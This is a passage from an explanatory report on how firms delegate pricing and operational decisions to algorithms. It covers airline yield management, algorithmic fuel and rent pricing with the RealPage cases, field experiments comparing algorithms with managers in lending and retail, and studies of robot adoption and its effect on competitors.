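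If enough bargain hunters want to fly, selling every seat at the low fare brings in $9,900. The rule brings in about $11,500 on average, even though seven or eight of the seats it holds back usually fly empty. The gain depends on the forecast. If no more than nine late customers ever came, holding back 27 seats would reduce average revenue to about $8,200.

The reservation system applies these limits to each request without human approval, so it acts within preset rules. American Airlines began research on the problem in the early 1960s. *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) describes how the airline's software split the task into three parts: how many tickets to sell beyond the plane's capacity, how many seats to offer at a discount, and how to divide seats among passengers with different connections. The airline estimated that yield management had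 gained it $1.4 billion in three years, and expected more than $500 million a year in future.

American's parent company made a net profit of about $0.9 billion from 1988 to 1990, so on this estimate it might have lost money without the software. But the estimate depends on a guess about what the same flights would have earned without it. The estimate also came from the airline, whose technology division sold such systems to other companies.

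### Did the algorithm sink People Express?

People Express started flying from Newark in 1981 with very low fares. In January 1985, American Airlines responded with Ultimate Super Savers, fares that were about as cheap but required early booking and covered only some seats. People Express's chief executive, Donald Burr, said his airline had been profitable "until American came at us with Ultimate Super Savers" and had then lost $50 million a month. MIT OpenCourseWare uses his account to teach yield management. Texas Air took over People Express at the end of 1986.

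Burr's explanation is plausible. In the example above, an airline without seat limits must either match a $99 fare on all 100 seats or lose the bargain hunters. With seat limits, it can match the fare on 73 seats and keep 27 for passengers who pay $220. A price war therefore cost American less than it cost People Express, which relied on low fares and had a reservation system too basic to manage many fares on each flight.

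The timing of People Express's losses fits less well with the claim that American's pricing ruined it. People Express lost about $28 million in 1985, the first year of American's new fares, and more than $100 million in the first half of 1986. Before the larger losses, it had bought Frontier Airlines, a struggling Denver company that went bankrupt in the summer of 1986. It had also expanded quickly on borrowed money. Burr had an incentive to blame a competitor's pricing rather than his own acquisition.

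American's managers chose the discount themselves, and they could have limited the number of cheap seats by hand, though less precisely. Southwest, another low-fare airline with simple prices, stayed profitable throughout. Yield management probably weakened People Express, which was already vulnerable. That would be a real competitive penalty, but nobody can say how much of the airline's failure it caused. A better test would compare People Express's results on routes where rivals used seat limits to match its fares with its results on similar routes where they didn't.

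By 1991 yield management was shaping ticket prices around the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Corporate Pricing Tool Could Be Costly to Consumers*. Airlines that adopted it after 1985 had some evidence from American's results and People Express's failure, although neither was a controlled test.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations allow a better comparison because they must report every price change to the competition authority. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between their prices and wholesale costs.

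No public list showed which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for structural breaks, or sudden and lasting changes, in how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a nearby rival. A station that made four price changes a day for a year and then nine a day from June onwards had probably installed the software. Most breaks came around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method. It could still misclassify some stations, since a new manager might also change prices more often.

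Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might adopt the software when a new competitor opens or local demand is rising. The researchers therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, which is something that makes a station's adoption more likely but has no other effect on the result. If headquarters decides to support the software, a station in Bremen becomes more likely to install it for reasons unrelated to local conditions. The method then estimates the effect of adoption using only the differences in adoption that the brand's decision explains.

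This would fail if the brand did something else at the same time that raised margins, such as introducing a loyalty card. Stations with no local competitor provide a check, because a loyalty card should raise their margins too. But adoption raised margins only at stations with rivals nearby. Assad puts this increase at 9% in an early working paper. In areas with exactly two stations, the average margin didn't change when one adopted, but rose by 28% when both did, which would be about 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre.

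Weaker competition explains this pattern better than improved forecasts of demand or wholesale costs, which would also help a station without rivals. In the working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. That delay would fit algorithms that slowly learn not to undercut each other, as some simulated pricing agents do. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software company had acted anticompetitively.

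### Avoiding a loss or sharing a gain

These results matter for the claim that competition forces firms to delegate. Suppose two stations each earn €100,000 a year from petrol, the software costs €2,000, and sales volumes stay the same. If earnings rise by 28% when both adopt, one station's profits are:

| | Rival doesn't adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Station doesn't adopt | €100,000 | €100,000 |
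| Station adopts | €98,000 | €126,000 |

A station without the software loses nothing when its rival adopts it, but misses a gain of €26,000. Neither station benefits from adopting first, so they can remain without the software indefinitely. Once both have it, neither wants to give it up, so that outcome is stable too. By contrast, when trading firms competed to get faster lines, a firm that didn't upgrade lost everything it had earned from trading races.

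If petrol stations faced the payoffs in this table, each would have a sound reason to follow its rival, so universal adoption would not be imitation. It also would not show that competition had forced anyone to delegate. Someone would still have to go first, perhaps because the software saved staff time or because a headquarters adopted it for hundreds of stations at once.

The evidence doesn't rule out a competitive penalty for stations that don't adopt. The average margin could have stayed the same because the adopter gained 1 cent a litre and its rival lost 1 cent. Margins also don't measure how much petrol each station sold, so the adopter could have taken customers from its rival without changing the average.

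### Fast sellers and slow sellers

Algorithms can raise prices without learning to cooperate. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that it is enough for one seller to change its prices faster than another. Brown and MacKay collected more than three million hourly price observations for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large online retailers. Each retailer changed prices at regular intervals, ranging from hourly to weekly. The faster retailers appeared to use automated rules that responded to their rivals' prices.

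In the price game described earlier, two firms that set prices at the same time each charge £20 and earn £100. Suppose instead that one shop sets its price every Sunday, while the other has an algorithm that responds within the hour. The algorithm cuts the fast shop's price by 40p for every £1 the slow shop takes off its own. A £1 cut then wins the slow shop 0.68 extra sales instead of 1, so it has less reason to undercut. The slow shop is in the same position as the firm that committed to a price in advance, so it charges more than £20, and the algorithm raises the fast shop's price by a smaller amount.

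The profits are therefore the same as in that case, about £104 for the slow shop and £120 for the fast one. The shops have made no agreement, and neither threatens to punish the other. The slow shop earns £16 less than its rival but £4 more than it did before the rival bought the algorithm. It has a reason to stay slow, because if it bought equally fast software and the shops went back to setting prices at the same time, each would earn £100 again.

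The retailers' prices fit this model. Slower retailers charged more for the same medicines, and Brown and MacKay estimate that prices were about 5% higher on average than they would have been if all five had set them at the same time. But the fastest retailers may have had lower costs, which would also explain their lower prices. The study also covers only five retailers and one type of product, so its findings may not apply to online shopping in general.

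### How RealPage recommends rents

The most disputed pricing algorithms are in American rental housing. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each type of apartment and length of lease. The software forecasts supply and demand and estimates how strongly tenants react to rent changes, using data from the building and, at least until recently, from other landlords. RealPage had two such products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, and in 2017 it bought its main competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO).

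According to the federal government's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, a property manager reviewed the software's rent recommendations every morning. The manager could accept many at once, but had to give a written business reason for each one refused. A RealPage adviser reviewed the reason and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. Making recommendations harder to refuse than to accept gave the software more of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

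Landlords could also turn on "auto-accept", which by default put rent changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week into effect without review. This was delegation in the strict sense, whereas without auto-accept the software formally only supported landlords' decisions.

Estimates of how often landlords followed the software vary widely. According to *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026), managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of recommendations. In the lawsuit, the rate was 40% to 50% for new leases from 2017 to mid-2023, counting only rents within 1% of the recommendation. More than 85% of rents were within 5%. For a $1,500 apartment, those margins are $15 and $75. The 1% measure misses managers who moved most of the way towards the recommendation, and the 5% measure includes managers who ignored the software but set a similar rent.

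### Better pricing or joint pricing

Calder-Wang and Kim used conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out when management companies adopted the pricing software. They combined these adoption dates with data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used the software, as did the 20 largest management companies. Nationally, it covered about 4.2 million homes, or a tenth of all rentals.

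The software made rents respond faster to the market. In the recession of 2008–10, buildings that used it charged less than similar buildings in the same city and had fewer empty apartments. During the recovery, they charged more and had more empty apartments. Calder-Wang and Kim didn't measure profits, but landlords should ordinarily earn more when rents follow demand than when they lag behind it.

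Higher rents in a recovery could also mean that the software was coordinating landlords, so the researchers compared neighbourhoods by how many buildings used the same software. Where more buildings did, the software's users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy, whereas stronger demand would normally raise both. The presence of a different company's software had no clear effect.

They then tested this more formally with a model of how tenants choose homes. If one building raises its rent by 1%, demand for it falls by about 3.3%. If all the buildings in the data do so, their combined demand falls by only about 1.3%, because fewer tenants have somewhere cheaper to go. Landlords who maximise their joint profit will therefore charge more than landlords who compete. The researchers calculated what the buildings' costs must have been under each of these two assumptions, given the rents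 charged, and checked the results against factors that should affect landlords' markups but not their costs. Joint profit maximisation fitted the data better than competition among users of the same software from 2009 to 2017, but not between users of rival products. For the period after RealPage bought LRO, they couldn't clearly distinguish full coordination from competition, perhaps because the two systems still ran separately.

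Rents averaged about $25 a month more per home under joint pricing than under competitive pricing in 2019. Across 4.2 million homes, that comes to about $1.26 billion a year, although Calder-Wang and Kim give the annual total as $1.5 billion. White House economists also tried to isolate the effect of coordination, in the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). Their estimate for 2023 was $70 a month per home and more than $3.8 billion in total, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. That works out to about 4.5 million homes, so the two estimates differ mainly in the extra rent per home.

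Neither estimate shows how the coordination arose. RealPage could have programmed it deliberately, or the software could have underestimated how many tenants would leave after a rent increase. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, also raise the possibility that pooling information can change rents even if nobody colludes.

### Why landlords bought it

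A landlord without pricing software could lose tenants in a recession, when adopters cut their rents first, and this risk is a reason to adopt the software. In normal times, the landlord would probably gain from its rivals' use of it, because tenants who left their more expensive buildings could move into the landlord's. Calder-Wang and Kim expect non-adopters to raise their rents in response.

Some landlords and RealPage staff were open about the benefits of acting together. The Justice Department quotes a landlord who liked the product because it used other subscribers' private data, and who added, "That's classic price fixing". It also quotes a RealPage executive who said that competitors' data could help a landlord find a $50 increase instead of a $10 one. These remarks show that the software attracted some people because rivals used it too, but they aren't evidence of what a typical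 customer wanted, since prosecutors choose the most damaging remarks.

A supplier of rent-pricing software arguably should avoid recommending joint prices, because a new customer charging more than its competitors would lose tenants and might cancel. But the benefit of joint pricing grows as more landlords join, which gives existing customers a reason to stay. RealPage's renewal rate was 96.5% in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim attribute this partly to changes in staff and organisation that are hard to reverse, though satisfied customers would renew too. Even at that rate, about 30% of customers would leave within ten years.

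### The cases and laws in late 2026

RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without a fine. It agreed to stop using competitors' private data to set current rents and to train its models on that data only once it is at least a year old, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*. Auto-accept must stay off unless the customer turns it on, and a court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

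Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that renters' lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large landlords ended in October 2026, when a federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the companies that settled deny wrongdoing and that the court did not decide who was right.

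Several states are still suing RealPage and argue that the federal settlement doesn't affect their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that the landlord LivCor agreed in June to pay nine of these states $7 million. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's separate case.

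Some states have also passed laws restricting pricing algorithms. In 2025, New York banned landlords from using algorithms to coordinate rents, and California restricted shared pricing algorithms in all industries from January 2026. New Jersey followed in July with the FAIR Act, which bans rent-setting software that relies on shared rental data, according to WHYY's *New Jersey takes aim at rent-setting algorithms used by landlords*. *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (Terziev and Gulker, 2026) argues that such laws are vague and differ from state to state, so landlords can't be sure what is legal.

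These restrictions mostly limit what the algorithms may do and leave landlords free to use them. They also apply to many competitors at once, so obeying them puts no landlord at a disadvantage. Renewal rates under the restrictions could help show why landlords bought the software. If customers keep renewing at close to 96.5% without their rivals' current data, they probably value the forecasts. If many leave, joint pricing may have been a large part of why they bought it, although some might leave to avoid another lawsuit.

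## Field experiments that compare algorithms with managers

If a landlord earns more after buying pricing software, the software may have forecast demand better, or it may have helped rival landlords raise rents together. A trial inside a single firm comes closer to isolating the difference in performance between algorithms and managers. If the firm randomly assigns cases to an algorithm or a person, both groups face the same market, so a large difference in results probably comes from who made the decision. Firms have run such trials in lending and in stocking shops. The evidence on hiring and clearance sales is weaker because nobody assigned the decisions at random.

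### Car loans

In 2013 one of the ten largest American car lenders launched a system that decided loan applications by itself, but kept its human underwriters. Each application had an equal chance of going to the system or to one of them. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which resulted in roughly 140,000 loans.

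Loans that people approved had a profitability of 26.4%. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more (95% confidence interval about 2.2 to 3.2), a relative improvement of 10.2%. The machine's borrowers were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default (interval about 0.8 to 2.4).

Some of the extra profit came from interest rates, which were 0.44 points higher on the machine's loans. Lenders compete for these loans, so a higher rate earns more on each loan but loses some customers. If the machine had made 10% fewer loans of the same size, the lender's total profit would have been slightly lower than with human underwriters (0.9 × 1.102 = 0.99).

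The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but that people did worse than the machine on riskier and more complex ones.

The underwriters' pay may explain part of this. According to Indarte (2021), in comments also titled *Rise of the Machines*, they earned an average of $41 per contract plus a quarterly bonus that depended on how their loans performed. The lender required a higher interest rate on risky loans above 125% of the car's value. Underwriters approved especially risky borrowers just below that limit, where they could still offer a competitive rate. On those loans, the machine's profit advantage was 7.5 points. The lender might have closed some of that gap by changing the bonus instead of replacing the underwriters.

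Indarte also points out that the data leave out rejected applicants, which makes it harder to check that the lottery was fair. She asks whether the machine would do as well in small-business lending, which depends more on soft information, such as a loan officer's impression of the owner. She also asks whether competition would erode the extra profit once many lenders had similar systems. A trial at one lender can't answer that question or measure what rivals without the system lose.

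Not all other lenders have followed. Khoei's *When Models Fail* finds that automation varies widely both between and within car lenders, and some still rely mostly on people. If every lender could gain a 10% profit advantage and those that ignored it lost out to competitors, human underwriting should be rare by now.

### Merchants who could overrule the software

Two retail experiments tested whether people should be able to override an algorithm. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car-parts retailer whose software recommended removing certain products from certain shops. Merchants, the employees who manage the product range, could keep those products on the shelves. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of shops and let the merchants decide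 in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77%.

The overrides reduced profit on mature and declining products but increased it on products with growing sales. The gain on growing products is better established than the average loss. In most of the study's robustness checks, the average loss was less than two standard errors from zero, so chance could plausibly explain it. The gain on growing products was nearly four or more standard errors from zero.

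A later experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, covered 17,476 products at a spare-parts chain. On average, profit was 4.92% higher on products where merchants could adjust the software's sales forecasts than on products where the software worked alone.

Merchants intervened differently in the two trials, which may explain the opposite results. In the earlier trial, a merchant who kept a product on the shelf rejected the software's recommendation entirely. In the later one, a merchant could change a forecast, for example from 10 to 12, and the algorithm still worked out which shops should stock the product. The earlier trial also covered only products that the software had marked for removal from at least 30 shops, where a merchant's fondness for a failing product could do a lot of damage.

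Both trials found that human input helped for products with growing sales. In the later trial, the average squared forecast error for these products was about 60% lower when merchants could make adjustments, while the error for established products was almost the same. A new product has little sales history for software to learn from, but the merchant may have talked to the supplier or seen sales of a similar product grow quickly.

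Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by the previous year's gross margin and found that the top fifth accounted for 97% of the extra profit. The software tended to do better without merchants' changes on products between the 10th and 40th percentiles. The chain could therefore have kept most of the gain by letting merchants adjust forecasts only for the top fifth. This would also have saved them a lot of work, since they were changing the forecasts for about four in five established products. But only 24 merchants took part, and another firm's merchants might be better or worse at adjusting forecasts.

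### Zara's clearance sales

An algorithm that outperforms managers doesn't help a firm if the managers ignore it. In 2008 the fashion retailer Zara tested a program that recommended prices for its end-of-season sales, and clearance revenue in the two pilot countries rose by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the program elsewhere but left pricing decisions to one manager in each country. These managers usually set prices every week and earned more when revenue was higher, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations.

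In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found that during the winter 2010 sales, managers accepted 61.0% of the algorithm's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in countries with franchises.

The program often recommended waiting when managers wanted to cut prices. Its median recommendation was no reduction that week, while the managers' median reduction was about 20%. Before the program was introduced, managers had usually cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale, and many kept doing so. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left. At €40 it would sell 70 for a total of €2,800, and at €25 it would sell all 100 for €2,500. The program would recommend €40, leaving 30 coats unsold. A manager who wanted to avoid leftover stock would choose €25 and take in €300 less.

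For each additional price they had to set within a product group, managers of Zara's own shops were 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendations, while franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely to. Some overloaded managers went back to a rule of thumb they already knew, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model overload shifts real authority to the subordinate.

In 2011 Zara began showing managers the revenue measure that the program was designed to maximise, but this had no clear effect. In 2012 it also began showing each manager their own figure from the year before. Franchise managers' acceptance of recommendations then rose by about 9.5 points relative to the other managers, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 13.

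Zara changed every manager's screen at the same time, so this was not a randomised trial. Compliance rose most among the franchise managers who had followed the program least, and fell among those who had followed it most. Some of this would have happened anyway, because unusually low and high figures tend to move back towards the average. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but many other things changed in those years.

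### Hiring against a test's advice

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms filling simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. Because the firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that did not have it yet.

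Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. That is valuable in a job where half of workers leave within about 99 days, after the firm has paid for weeks of training. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval includes the 12% found in an earlier study of shop workers. The 15 firms had chosen to buy the test, presumably because they expected it to help, so other firms might gain less.

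Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a recruiter hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went without a job. A one-standard-deviation increase in a recruiter's exception rate was associated with job tenures 6% to 7% shorter. Recruiters who made more exceptions should have found better workers if they made them only when they had noticed something the test had missed. The researchers also looked at applicants whom recruiters passed over one month and hired later. Green-rated applicants in this group stayed about 14% longer than the red-rated applicants hired ahead of them and about 4% longer than the yellow-rated ones, though the second difference could be due to chance. They found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

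The main weakness is that the data show who took a job but not who received an offer, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined looks the same as one who ignored the greens. The results hold when the researchers consider only cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where recruiters were less likely to have run out of greens. But the researchers did not randomly assign recruiters to make more or fewer exceptions, so those who made many may have differed in other ways.

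### When overrides help

In the coffee shop, the software forecasts sales of 80 bags, but the manager knows that the street will close and only 50 will sell. The forecast is 30 too high. Reducing it by less than 60 makes it more accurate, but reducing it by 70 leaves it 40 too low. The manager can therefore be right about the street and still make the forecast worse by reducing it too much.

Kesavan and colleagues use a general version of this condition. If ε is the algorithm's error and η is the person's adjustment, the variance of the new error is

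var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

Adjustments reduce the variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η), which means they must offset the algorithm's errors by more than the noise they add. In the spare-parts trial, merchants' adjustments added about 2,360 to the variance and removed about 4,130, so they reduced it overall.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* combines data from six studies with about 147,000 forecasts, and finds that human adjustments improved accuracy for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when they were large. This may be because people raise forecasts when they feel hopeful, but cut them sharply only when they have definite bad news, such as a street closure.

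*Automating the B2B Salesperson* modeled each salesperson's past pricing at a company that sells to other businesses, then tested the models in a field experiment. Salespeople did better than the models on unusual or complex quotes, and a proposed system that combined the two did better than either alone. In car lending, by contrast, people did worst on complex cases. Who should decide therefore depends less on complexity than on whether the person knows something useful that the algorithm doesn't and gains by using that knowledge well.

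Small-business lending fits this explanation. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a lender whose loan officers made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when a decision used more soft information, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. This was not a randomised trial, and the researchers had to calculate what the AI would have earned by itself. They assumed that if the AI had refused a loan, the lender would have lent the money elsewhere at the previous month's average interest rate.

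In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

### Why an average gain doesn't justify removing the override

Suppose a shop places 100 orders. The software's order is £10 better than the manager's in 90 cases and £50 worse in the other ten, when the manager knows about something like a street closure. Compared with leaving every order to the manager, the results are:

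| Who decides | Gain over the manager alone |
|---|---|
| Software, with no overrides | £400 |
| Software, with overrides in the ten cases where the manager knows better | £900 |
| Software, with overrides in those ten cases and 60 others | £300 |

A trial that compared the software alone with the manager alone would show a gain of £400 and might persuade the owner to abolish overrides, even though well-chosen overrides would add another £500. The owner would be right to abolish them, however, if the manager overrode more than 50 orders unnecessarily. The car-loan trial compared people's decisions with a machine's, and had no group in which people could correct the machine. It therefore supports replacing the lender's old process, but doesn't show that overrides would be harmful.

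Field experiments can also undervalue managers' overrides by missing rare events. Suppose overrides cost a firm £1,000 a year through bad judgement, but save it £50,000 in a crisis that has a 5% chance of happening each year. They are worth keeping, because the average saving of £2,500 a year exceeds the cost. But there is about a 90% chance that a two-year trial would include no crisis and show only the cost. Khoei uses the COVID-19 pandemic to study this problem in car lending, since underwriting models trained on earlier years had no data on a similar event.

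Being able to override an algorithm can also make people more willing to delegate to it. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants set prices for imaginary firms and used a pricing algorithm more when they could override it. A firm that removes overrides to get the most from its software might therefore meet more resistance from its managers.

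### Amazon and the new buying agents

Amazon has probably gone further than any of these firms in taking retail decisions away from managers, but the public evidence comes mostly from press accounts. Bloomberg reported in 2018, citing current and former employees, that Amazon had moved much of its demand forecasting, ordering and price negotiation from retail managers to software. The company called the programme "Hands off the Wheel". Later reports say that it began around 2012 and that many of the managers moved to other jobs.

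Amazon's growth in total sales from $61 billion in 2012 to $233 billion in 2018 doesn't show that the software made better decisions than the managers, because Amazon also gained millions of customers and expanded its cloud business in those years. A useful test would have left a random selection of products with managers and compared their profits with those of the products handled by software. Returning decisions to the managers would have become harder once they had left those roles.

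Amazon could easily switch off one of its pricing algorithms. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, the Federal Trade Commission alleges that an algorithm called Project Nessie raised prices where it predicted that other shops would follow, and earned Amazon more than $1 billion. The agency says Amazon paused it several times when the company expected more public attention. Amazon says it designed the algorithm to stop prices from falling to unsustainable levels, and scrapped it because it didn't work as intended. If the allegation is right, a field experiment with Nessie would have shown higher profits even though the algorithm was no better than a manager at judging demand.

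Other retailers are now giving buying decisions to AI agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) says that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Both that paper and Modern Retail (2026) cite Pactum's website for Walmart's use of its agents, and Pactum has an interest in advertising a famous customer. The paper's 9,840 test negotiations were between AI systems, without the approval rules and human sign-offs that companies normally use. They can show how two agents bargain with each other, but not whether Walmart gets better terms by using an agent instead of a human buyer.

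### Missing trials and slow results

Published trials may exaggerate how much algorithms outperform managers. Suppose an algorithm raises profit by 2%, and many firms test it in trials with a standard error of 3 percentage points. If journals publish only statistically significant gains, about one trial in ten will be published, and the average gain in those trials will be about 7%. Firms can add to the bias by refusing to let researchers publish embarrassing results.

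The evidence on overrides shows less sign of this, since the two car-parts experiments reached opposite conclusions and appeared in the same journal. The car-loan result is also too precise to be due to chance, but a lender whose new system had lost money might never have shared its data. Registering trials in advance helps because others can see that a trial took place even if nobody publishes the result. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* is a registered plan to randomize loan officers' access to an AI assistant at a bank.

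Trials also favour decisions with quick results, and even car loans are slow to produce them. When Jansen and colleagues analysed their data, the final outcome of about 85% of the loans was still uncertain. The machine's advantage was similar, at 2.5 points, among the 19,000 or so loans whose outcome was certain. For loans just below the 125% limit, the machine had no clear benefit on default rates after 12 or 18 months. The benefit was about 4 points after two years and 8 after three, so a one-year trial would not have detected it.

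Decisions such as where to build a factory or which medicine to develop can take ten years to show results, and a firm makes too few of them to compare people with an algorithm.

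## Statistical studies of how delegation spreads

A trial inside one firm can't measure what the firm's rivals lose or whether they copy it, so studying these effects takes data on many firms or countries over several years. Such data usually show that similar firms adopt a technology at about the same time, but showing that one firm's choice affected another's is much harder.

### Why clusters of adopters don't prove influence

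In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described what he called the reflection problem. Somebody who sees a person and their mirror image move together, but knows nothing about mirrors, can't tell which is causing the other to move. A researcher who sees that shops buy software when their neighbours do faces a similar problem.

*The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) describes the three kinds of effect that Manski distinguished. Shops in one town may buy ordering software because the same supplier opened an office there (a correlated effect), because of what their neighbours are like, such as large and busy (an exogenous effect), or because their neighbours bought it (an endogenous effect). Competition and imitation are both endogenous effects.

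The usual model of such effects, which *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (2026) examines, can be simplified to

Y = βȲ + γX + δX̄.

Y is a shop's chance of buying the software, X is its size, and Ȳ and X̄ are the averages for its town. Influence is β. Averaging the equation over the town gives Ȳ = (γ + δ)X̄/(1 − β), and putting this back into the first equation gives

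Y = γX + [(βγ + δ)/(1 − β)]·X̄.

Data on sizes and purchases determine γ and the value of the square bracket, but not β and δ separately. Suppose γ and the bracket are both 10 percentage points. Shops could be responding strongly to each other's purchases (β = 0.5, δ = 0), or they could be ignoring each other's purchases while shops in towns with large shops have some other reason to buy (β = 0, δ = 10). Both cases produce the same data, but a grant that directly made every shop 10 points more likely to buy would raise purchases by 20 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

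Correlated effects can be just as misleading. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) reviews a Danish study by Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, which found that firms with many science graduates tended to adopt what it calls core AI, while firms with other graduates tended to adopt generative AI. Two firms that recruit from the same university might therefore choose the same technology without either influencing the other.

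*Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) explains that to measure influence, researchers need something that changes the neighbours' behaviour but doesn't affect the firm directly. The study of German petrol stations used decisions by brand headquarters for this. *Friends, Key Players and the Adoption and Use of Experience Goods* (2024) uses timing instead. A purchase this week can't have caused a friend's purchase last week, so the direction of influence is clear. But a price cut that lasts a fortnight could still explain both purchases.

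Another approach uses the network of competition between firms. If firm A competes with B, and B competes with C, but A and C never meet, then C's size should affect A only through B, so it can be used to estimate B's influence on A. This works best when firms have different sets of rivals. *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments* warns that these indirect measures may vary so little between firms that they reveal almost nothing. Random assignment is the most convincing solution, but it is difficult when the subjects are whole companies.

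### Factories that bought robots and their competitors

Some of the clearest measurements of a competitive penalty come from studies of industrial robots. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 of them, about 1%, bought robots in those years, but these firms employed 20% of the workers.

Value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) grew by about 20% more at firms that bought robots than at similar firms in the same industry, and total hours of work grew by 10.9% more. These differences may overstate the robots' effect, because firms with better prospects were probably more likely to buy them. Among the top 1% of firms by sales in each industry, 13% bought robots, while almost none of the smallest fifth did.

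The researchers also measured each firm's exposure to competitors that used robots. Suppose a company makes 60% of its sales in paint, where robot adopters have 30% of the market, and 40% in glue, where they have 10%. Its exposure is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%. A company that sells only paint has an exposure of 30%. They compared firms like these, which share a main industry but differ in what else they sell, so a general slump in paint could not produce the result.

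Effects of a 10-point rise in exposure to competitors with robots, with approximate 95% intervals, were:

| | Every firm counts equally | Larger employers count more |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | −1.1% (−2.0 to −0.1) | −2.5% (−4.6 to −0.4) |
| Value added | −1.0% (−2.0 to 0.0) | −2.1% (−5.2 to +1.0) |

The loss of work is therefore better established than the loss of output, although Acemoglu and colleagues describe both as significant. The loss of output is also modest compared with the adopters' growth. If exposure rose by 20 points, an average firm would lose about 2% of its value added over five years, while a firm that bought robots would gain about 20%.

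Across an industry, a 20-percentage-point rise in robot adoption went with 3.2% less employment. Adopters' own hiring added 0.7%, while losses linked to competitors' robots subtracted 3.9%. Part of this gap arises because adopters can take over rivals' sales without hiring as many workers as those rivals lose. However, the robots were not assigned at random, so the estimate may include losses with other causes. For example, if cheap imports hit some of these markets, they could have pushed large firms to automate and destroyed jobs at the others, and some of those losses would be wrongly attributed to robots.

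Spanish data show a similar pattern over a longer period. In *Robots and Firms* (2020), Koch, Manuylov and Smolka used an annual survey of around 1,900 manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that went on to buy robots were already larger and more productive. To allow for this, the researchers compared how adopters and non-adopters changed over time, giving more weight to non-adopters that had resembled adopters before adoption. Adopters' output rose by 20% to 25% within four years, and their employment rose by about 10%.

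*Robots and firms*, a VoxEU summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that firms without robots lost 10% of their jobs when the share of their industry's sales made by firms with robots rose from zero to half. That is about 2% for each rise of 10 percentage points, which is between the two French estimates. Output at the firms without robots fell by even more, and more of them closed.

A third study, *Robots and Work*, finds that employment at American plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 rose by about 15% relative to similar plants, while plants without robots lost workers. Unlike the French study, it finds almost no change in total employment in those industries. Non-adopters did worse than adopters in all three countries, though the studies differ on the overall effect on jobs.

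These studies don't measure the delegation of management decisions, because industrial robots replace physical tasks such as welding, painting and lifting. A factory full of robots may still have a person who sets every price and approves every order. But the penalty for competitors could arise in the same way when firms delegate management decisions. Robots reduce production costs, so adopters can charge less and competitors lose sales. Among the French exporters, firms that bought robots did lower their prices.

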